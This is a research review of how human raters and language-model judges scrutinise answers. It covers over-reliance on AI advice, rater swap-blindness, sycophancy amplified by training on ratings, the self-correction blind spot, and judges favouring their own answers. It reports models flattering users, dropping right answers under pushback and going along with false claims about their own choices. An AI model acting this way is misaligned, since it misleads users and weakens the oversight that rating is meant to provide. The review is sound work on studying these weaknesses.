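Weighting calorie estimates equally works well because individual errors tend to cancel out, but arguments shouldn't be weighted equally, since one sound argument should outweigh five bad ones. Someone with no opinion has nothing to defend, so she should be less hostile to an argument than an opponent would be. But if Sperber and colleagues are right that people check a claim more closely when it clashes with their beliefs, she is also likely to check it less closely. This may be why the people who rated strangers' solutions in Rodriguez and Oppenheimer's study also overlooked side effects.

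Reading an opposing argument might give such a person the clash she lacks, since she would have to work out which argument was wrong. The calorie studies don't show whether this works, because the advisers gave only numbers. The marriage-puzzle experiments that presented both sides don't settle it either, because everyone in them had already chosen an answer.

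## Do human raters scrutinise AI arguments

People in the 2016 experiments were strict with an argument that seemed to be someone else's and contradicted an answer they believed was their own. Raters of AI arguments also judge text they didn't write, but it may not contradict an answer of their own.

### How the rating task differs

In the 2016 study, the "someone else" was supposedly another participant, and people may judge a machine's arguments differently. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one of their four experiments, 263 people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was either another participant or the language model GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. When the adviser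 disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person.

Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly identified it as an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so people may have been responding to the fuller arguments rather than to the source. But nothing here suggests that people are stricter with an argument because a machine produced it.

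Participants in the 2016 study had also picked an answer to every problem and written a reason for it, but a rater can compare two answers to a tax question without working out the tax herself. If she has no answer of her own, neither contradicts her. The two answers may contradict each other, but it isn't clear that this would make her as careful as a challenge to her own view would.

### Four situations a rater can be in

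Suppose Helen rates answers to this question: a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, so what did it cost before? The right answer is £100. A tempting wrong answer is £96, which people get by adding 20% of £80 back on. The table shows what we would expect Helen to do if disagreement is what makes people strict.

| Helen's own answer | The model's answer | What Helen is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
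| None | £96 | Accept it after a loose check |
| £100 | £96 | Check it strictly and reject it |
| £96 | £96 | Accept it after a loose check |
| £96 | £100 | Check it strictly, then accept or reject it |

If Helen hasn't worked out the price, an explanation that adds the discount back on will sound sensible. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people without an opinion tend to weigh advice evenly, but that wouldn't help Helen if she saw only one answer, or two that made the same mistake.

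If the rater has worked out that the coat cost £100, selective laziness helps the developer, because she will look for the flaw in the £96 answer and probably find it. But she hardly needs to be good at judging arguments, since she could reject £96 without reading the explanation.

When Helen and the model have both arrived at the wrong answer of £96, the model's explanation matches her own reasoning. She is as lenient with it as she was with herself, and she may become more confident in her mistake.

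The outcome is hardest to predict when Helen believes the answer is £96 and the model's answer is £100. She will judge that answer strictly even though it is correct. If she checks it by taking 20% off £100, she will get £80 and see that she was wrong. Otherwise she will mark the answer down, and training will make the model slightly less likely to give it again.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If raters are selectively lazy, they should over-rely when they have no view or share the model's mistake, and under-rely when they are wrong and the model is right.

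### What strict raters would approve

We can estimate how much strictness helps by assuming that raters judge AI answers the way people judged their own arguments when these were presented as someone else's. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from logic puzzles, which are very different from rating AI answers.

The Non-Detectors in the second 2016 experiment accepted 57% of the arguments for valid answers and 31% of those for invalid ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and half are wrong. Raters who accepted answers at those rates would approve 285 right answers and 155 wrong ones, so 65% of the approved answers would be right. When people wrote arguments for their own answers, they kept 76% of the valid answers and 80% of the invalid ones. Raters who accepted the model's answers at those rates would approve 380 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Only 49% of the approved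 answers would then be right, slightly less than the 50% they would get by approving everything.

The strict raters would also reject 43% of the right answers. As models improve, right answers make up more of the rejections. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were right, 94% of the answers strict raters approved would be right, but so would 387 of the 456 they rejected. A developer who trained the model to avoid the rejected answers would mostly be training it to avoid right ones.

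Even the 65% figure is optimistic, because people in the 2016 experiments disagreed with every disguised argument they judged. If raters instead agreed with half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and accepted the answers they agreed with at the lenient rates, only 55% of the approved answers would be right.

Many raters compare two answers instead of approving them one at a time. Strictness doesn't affect a comparison, because a rater who dislikes both answers still has to pick one, even if both are wrong. The choice depends on discrimination, the rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.7, a rater would choose a right answer over a wrong one a little over two-thirds of the time.

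### Following an AI that is wrong

People who read AI answers are often much less strict than this. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

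In the first of the three experiments, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People who could use the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it wasn't. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 80% of the time, compared with 73% across all three experiments, which is why press reports give both numbers.

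Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to come up with anyway, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people opened it 53% of the time, and having access to it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27 of every 100 times they opened it. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

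So the experiment combines two of Helen's situations, neither of which gives people much reason to check. Nobody had to commit to an answer before opening the chatbot, and many people were inclined to make the same mistake it made. People were also more confident with access to the chatbot, rating their confidence at 77% on average compared with 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

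In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided questions with tempting wrong answers by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they compared those who had access to the model's answers with those who didn't.

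In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the advice and 76 with it. Across the experiments that scored answers, people with no money at stake got 27.5% right without AI advice and 9.2% with it. Those with the advice attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up a right answer that they knew or could have guessed.

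Raters can't choose whether to see the model's answer, so the last of the five experiments is closest to their situation. In that experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who doesn't know what colour the uniform was, and has found AI systems reliable before, may reasonably accept an answer from one. The experiments are better evidence of how an available answer affects people than of whether they are foolish to use it. For training, the distinction hardly matters, because a wrong answer that a rater trusts gets a good rating whether or not the trust was reasonable.

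These results look very different from those of the usual advice experiments, where people give little weight to someone else's estimate. One likely reason is that people in those experiments give their own estimate first.

### When people have already answered

In each of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. In the first three experiments, they then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, or in some groups only read its answer. This comes close to reproducing the conditions of the 2016 study without false labels, because participants had given their own answers and the model argued against them on many of the questions.

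In one experiment, 128 students each had five conversations with an AI model and never learned whether it had been right. The last conversation was about a question on which they had felt especially unsure, and the model always argued against their answer. It persuaded them 90% of the time if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, and 89% of the time if it had argued for the wrong answer in all four. It was also no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

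Low confidence explains some of this, so Jones and colleagues ran a harder test with 420 students. The model argued for the wrong answer to a final question that each student had already answered correctly with great confidence, 95% on average. Among students who had received no feedback, 38% gave up their right answer if the model's earlier arguments had all been for right answers, and 48% did so if they had all been for wrong ones, but the difference was not significant. The arguments made it easier to mislead students who had been right, since the figures were 19% and 16% when the model only stated its answer.

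The model's arguments also helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. The earlier conversations were about other questions that students had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with them and they got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Students who saw only the bare answers accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Some of the difference could come from growing trust in the model, because each student's model was either always right or always wrong in these conversations. But trust can't explain all of it, since the model's record made no significant difference to the last conversation.

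The table compares these results with the disguised arguments and with Shaw and Nave's first experiment. A negative cutoff means people leaned towards accepting.

| What people judged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own arguments, disguised as a stranger's | 57% | 31% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5's arguments against their confident answers | 81% | 48% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
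| A chatbot's answers to puzzles | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.1 |

The tasks differ too much for small differences in d′ to be meaningful. But people seem to have been about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones in all three tasks, and far more willing to accept what an AI offered. If half of the answers had been wrong, 63% of those approved by people talking to GPT-4.5 would have been right, close to the 65% for the disguised arguments, and these people would have rejected only 19% of the right answers. For people using the chatbot, 54% of the approved answers would have been right. Greater leniency therefore isn't always worse, but it does the most harm when wrong answers are common and people accept nearly all of them.

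### Reasons for an answer they turned down

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 people on the task of rating answers for AI training, which none of the people above were doing. Each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public training dataset and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked why they had picked it. On four of these pages, however, the heading "You selected this response as the better one" appeared above the answer they had rejected.

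Raters pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters pointed out none of their four. One rater compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and preferred the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation instead, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun. The rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

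Not all the explanations were like this. Wu sorted them by whether they matched the answer on the page or the one the rater had actually chosen.

| What the rater wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 69 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had turned down | 42 |
| Gave a reason too vague to fit either | 71 |

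A developer might ask raters to explain their choices to try to catch careless ones. Someone comparing each explanation with the answer on the page could have noticed a problem in the 69 cases where the reason belonged to the other answer. In the remaining 113 cases where nobody objected, the explanation would have looked fine. Raters spent about as long explaining swapped answers as genuine ones and wrote about as much, so neither time nor length would have distinguished the two.

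A rater's written justification can show that she read the answer, but it is poor evidence that she tested it. Selective laziness gives us a reason to expect this, because the justification is her own argument for a choice she believes she has made, and people check such arguments least.

Wu's experiment was small and is reported in a single-author preprint. Language models did much of the sorting, although Wu checked their classifications. The page also hid the rater's chosen answer, whereas real rating tools often keep both answers in view. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was careless. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, since these raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some raters probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet, as people did in the pupil experiments. In a final questionnaire, nine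 raters described the trick although they hadn't objected to any swaps.

### Answers that echo the rater

If raters check an answer loosely when they agree with it, a model can get good ratings by agreeing with them. Researchers call this tendency in language models sycophancy. It can develop without any intention to please if training rewards answers that match what raters already think more often than answers that don't.

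Suppose Helen believes that a coat cost £96 when it actually cost £100. If she treats a model's answers as people in the 2016 study treated their own and a stranger's arguments, she will accept £96 about 80% of the time and £100 about 57% of the time. A model trained on her ratings would get higher ratings by repeating her mistake than by correcting it.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. When a team started with a wrong answer and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. That agreement gave the team a reason to stop looking, even though the other system had contradicted them.

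Flattery may work in a similar way, since praising someone's reasoning is a way of agreeing with them before asking them to change their mind. Jones and colleagues found that, of the tactics their advisers used, flattery was the most closely associated with success. This is only an association, because nobody assigned advisers to flatter or not.

People also don't necessarily prefer the answers that help them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. The style they liked best added background facts that drew attention away from the key point, and it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Plain statements of the decisive evidence helped a great deal but ranked only in the middle, although participants said they wanted advice that was short and easy to follow.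 Confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't help. The ranking of the styles is uncertain because the researchers wrote the advice themselves and used only five claims for each style. But a system trained on these people's preferences would not have learned to give the most useful advice.

The model can also change its answer to match the rater's view. Wu cites research, including Kim and Khashabi (2025), showing that language models abandon right answers when users push back, especially in conversation. If Helen objects that the coat must have cost £96 and the model agrees, she has nothing left to dispute. She might then rate the new answer higher than the original, which would reward the model for changing its answer.

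Collecting more ratings can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of a wrong belief that raters share. Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026), whom Wu also cites, argue that training on human ratings can amplify sycophancy when the ratings are biased in this way. Wu's own experiments with reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices and then score new answers, suggest that mistakes do more harm in close calls. Reversing 30% of the ratings did little damage when the reversed pairs had a clear winner, but reversing the same number of close calls nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned. A rater's existing opinion is also most likely to determine the rating in close calls.

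This evidence makes it plausible that raters don't scrutinise answers they agree with and that training then produces more of those answers, but it is indirect. A direct test would give raters the same wrong answer, vary whether they already believed it, and measure their ratings.

### Answering before reading

Since disagreement makes people stricter, a developer could have raters commit to an answer before they see the model's. Helen, for example, would have to write down a price for the coat first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) traces it to Buçinca and colleagues. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that people rely less on wrong AI recommendations when they have to decide before seeing them.

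Jones and colleagues' experiments show that committing to an answer first is not enough by itself. Everyone in them did so, and the model's arguments still led many people to give up right answers they had been almost certain of. Confidence seems to matter more than commitment. Across the experiments, the surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. No group read the arguments without answering first, so we can't tell how much worse such a group would have done.

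The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* did much better. The AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, so they were slightly more prone to stubbornness than to gullibility. Sabouri and colleagues' participants also gave a verdict before they could ask for advice, and their accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Evidently, people who have answered first can still learn from what they read.

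A rater who commits to a wrong answer may then stick to it, as students in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's study often did with their first estimates. If Helen writes down £96, she goes from having no opinion to having a wrong one, and she will then judge the right answer more strictly and her own more leniently.

Whether it is worthwhile to have raters answer first depends on how often they are right. We can extend the earlier illustration by assuming that half of the model's answers are wrong, that raters who are wrong make the same mistake as the model, and that they accept answers at the 2016 rates. If the raters get 80% of the questions right, 64% of the answers they approve will be right. If they get only 20% right, the figure falls to 46%, which is worse than the 50% the developer would get by approving everything. Answering first therefore suits questions that raters can mostly solve.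 Unless the developer can find experts, it helps least on the hard questions, where the developer most needs help.

Paying people for accuracy and telling them whether they were right also helps. When Shaw and Nave did both, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discriminating, not just more suspicious. Money alone helped less in the three experiments where Marcoccia and colleagues tested it. Participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Those with AI advice got between 14% and 17% right, which was better than without the money, but people with no AI advice got at least 27% right.

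Feedback can also lead people to trust a model when it is wrong. In Jones and colleagues' test with confident students, those who had learned that the model was right four times out of four gave up a right answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had seen the same arguments without feedback. Those who had learned that it was wrong four times out of four did so only 21% of the time. Raters who work with a model that is usually right would be in much the same position as the first group. Developers could also give feedback only on questions they had already settled.

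Showing people how certain the AI is may be more useful than asking how certain they are. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's certainty significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to its accuracy. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference, and they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In the coat problem, an explanation that tells Helen to take 20% off £100 and see whether she gets £80 lets her check the answer in seconds, even if she couldn't have worked it out herself. An explanation that only describes how the model reached its answer gives her nothing to check.

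## Do language models go easier on their own text

Developers also use language models as raters, because models can judge thousands of answers that people lack the time and money to check. A model that is lenient with its own text would let its own mistakes pass. Such leniency is easier to test for in models than in people. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive their participants, about half of whom said they had noticed. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with hidden markers showing whether each turn is the user's or the model's. An experimenter can therefore move a statement from one turn to the other without changing its wording.

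### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared how models treat the same error in the user's turn and in their own. One of the problems asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the user asks the question and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the error in the first version, but in the second it ends its turn without correcting it.

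If a model can fix an error in the user's turn, it can't be ignorance that stops it from fixing the same error in its own. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's turn / correction rate in the user's turn)

A correction counts if the model reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both places, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with an error inserted into the working, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model-written solutions. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

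| Problems | Corrected in the user's turn | Corrected in its own turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| School maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

For the trivial questions, the calculation is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%. The average over the three sets is 41.4%. Tsui also tested 14 open-source non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem at length before answering. Their average blind spot was 64.5%.

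Individual models differed widely from the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout fixed 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B fixed 0.4%. A high blind spot can also come from a small difference between two low rates. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it fixed only 18% of the errors in the user's turn and 2% in its own.

### Why models leave the errors alone

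When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but rarely started to without such a cue.

Tsui's explanation is that the models were trained on very few replies that correct themselves. In most of the datasets that developers use to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections of text generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

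To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, so they probably taught the model to correct itself rather than to calculate better. The 76.0% somewhat overstates the benefit, because on two of the three sets the model also became worse at fixing errors in the user's turn, which makes the blind spot look smaller. But on school maths, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%, so most of the improvement was real.

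Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. They treat an error as a disturbance that the model passes from each word to the next. The disturbance dies out if a number called the spectral radius, ρ, is below 1, and persists if ρ is 1 or more. They claim to prove that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" works if its effect on the model's internal state is larger than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

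Under Petrova and Vejsiu's theory, a model has a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but they concede that their threshold is "vacuous" in that range. To explain Tsui's result with "Wait", they assume that ρ is 0.95, although their own estimates for two ordinary chat models are 1.22 and 1.31. They also argue that a user's error arrives as fixed text while the model's own error arises during its processing, but in Tsui's main experiment both errors arrived as fixed text.

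Their data are doubtful too. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any correction, the same figure Tsui reports for 14 models. But their rates for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. Tsui's explanation has much better support, because changing the training data changed the blind spot.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Most of Tsui's results show how models respond to errors they might never have made, since models rarely write that 1 + 1 is 3. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their mistakes in ordinary use. To address this, Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's turn, the models fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui considers this a lower bound on how many of their own errors the models had the knowledge to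 catch, since they might have been able to catch others too. But some of these successes may have been luck, because a model that gets a problem wrong once may get it right on a second attempt, no matter who the error is attributed to.

The design also can't separate authorship from position in the conversation. When the error is in the user's turn, the model responds by starting a new reply, which is a natural place to object, but when the error is in its own turn, it is partway through a reply that may already look finished. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the effect of conversational role.

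Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the two. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and kept the problems where the model failed to correct it. In some conditions, they then repeated the false step word for word, labelled as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory, before asking the model to check its reasoning and identify any wrong result. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the error. In those ten, the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

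Repetition alone doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the false step in the same position but as part of the model's own working, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 with the memory label. But each combination had just 30 problems, and the range of 23 to 93 points counts only the most successful label. The labels also didn't significantly change how often the final answer was right, because the models often worked it out correctly without mentioning the false step.

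How leniently a model judges a text may depend on whether it actually wrote the text, as well as on whether the text is presented as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that they often rate the same action more favourably when it appears in their own turn. This bias was strongest for actions the models had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions from other models or people.

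### Reasoning models

Tsui found that reasoning models either had a small blind spot or recovered from errors in their own turn more often than from errors in the user's. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning text recovered from 91.6% of the school maths errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's. Chen and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from relabelling for gpt-oss-20B, and for Qwen3-30B only the memory label helped. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the error every time, whatever the label, though they ran only 57 trials with it.

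A reasoning model can also reach the right answer without visibly correcting an error in its working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an error was inserted into their working on school maths problems, R1 models left it uncorrected but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 43%. Counting only explicit corrections would therefore underestimate how often some models recover from an error.

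These results come from models that are at least a year old. Newer commercial models are hard to test with Tsui's method because most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply.

### Telling a judge it chose the other answer

Wu adapted the swap that fooled most of the human raters and tried it on fifteen models. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. When a model chose answer B, Wu told it that it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose B because it moved the conversation towards practical steps. The model was then told that it had preferred A, and it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a tangent.

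The models had an advantage over the human raters because their first reply and its reasons were still in the conversation. Wu therefore ran another version in which the first reply contained only the chosen letter. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had caught the false statement by comparing it with their earlier wording.

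A model that accepts the statement may still have noticed the mismatch, since it may have been trained to go along with what users say. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%, so being able to tell which answer it chose evidently doesn't make a model stand by it.

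### Do model judges favour their own answers?

The simplest test of favouritism is how often a judge ranks its own answer above the others. But a model that writes the best answers should win often even if it judges fairly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer,

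self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from its own model

First place counts as 1, so a positive result means a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows three of them. The average places are derived from the published win rates and self-preference figures.

| Judge | Comparisons its own answer won | Place it gave its own answer | Place the others gave it | Self-preference |
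|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5 looks like the most biased of the three judges by win rate, but the other judges also rated its answers the best. It still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by about as much as it could, since an answer in second place can only move up one place. Qwen 3.8 27B shows little bias by win rate, but it ranked its own weak answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

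The models favoured their own answers even without labels showing who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. One explanation is that a model agrees with its own answer. For example, a model that favours a certain drug for a condition will recommend that drug and then give higher ranks to answers that recommend it. It may also prefer its own style. Either would produce favouritism without the model recognising its own work.

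The other judges could be mistaken, and the doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete, so the comparison doesn't show that the models misjudged their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's true quality.

A judge may also choose its own inferior answer because the question is hard, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

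### How far the comparison with people goes

The blind spot looks a lot like selective laziness, because both people and models are able to catch errors that they miss in their own work. Most of the people who were fooled in the 2016 study rejected their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had made them, and many models correct an error in the user's turn but not the same error in their own.

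But the 2016 disguise also gave people a different answer to defend, whereas Tsui changed only where the error appeared. The answer 3 contradicts what a model has learned about 1 + 1 equally in both turns, so the difference can't come from whether the model agrees with it. Tsui's result is therefore closer to the source claim, while the evidence on people fits the agreement claim better. Agreement could easily explain why model judges prefer their own text, and why people rate their own solutions higher than others do.

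Tsui's test also contains only errors, so unlike the 2016 study it can't measure how well a judge tells errors from sound reasoning. A model that objected to everything users said might do well on Tsui's trivial questions, some of which have only two possible answers, but it would be a poor judge.

Even if the patterns in people and models matched exactly, they could have different causes. Mercier's explanation for people depends on a listener who will object to weak reasons. The models' blind spot can be explained without such a listener, and it shrank when they were trained on a few thousand examples of correction.

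Tsui suggests that models inherit the blind spot from people, who write and prefer polished answers without visible mistakes. A careful writer who finds an error usually deletes it, so the finished text contains no correction for a model to learn from. Models could therefore have acquired the blind spot from people who checked their own work thoroughly, rather than through laziness.
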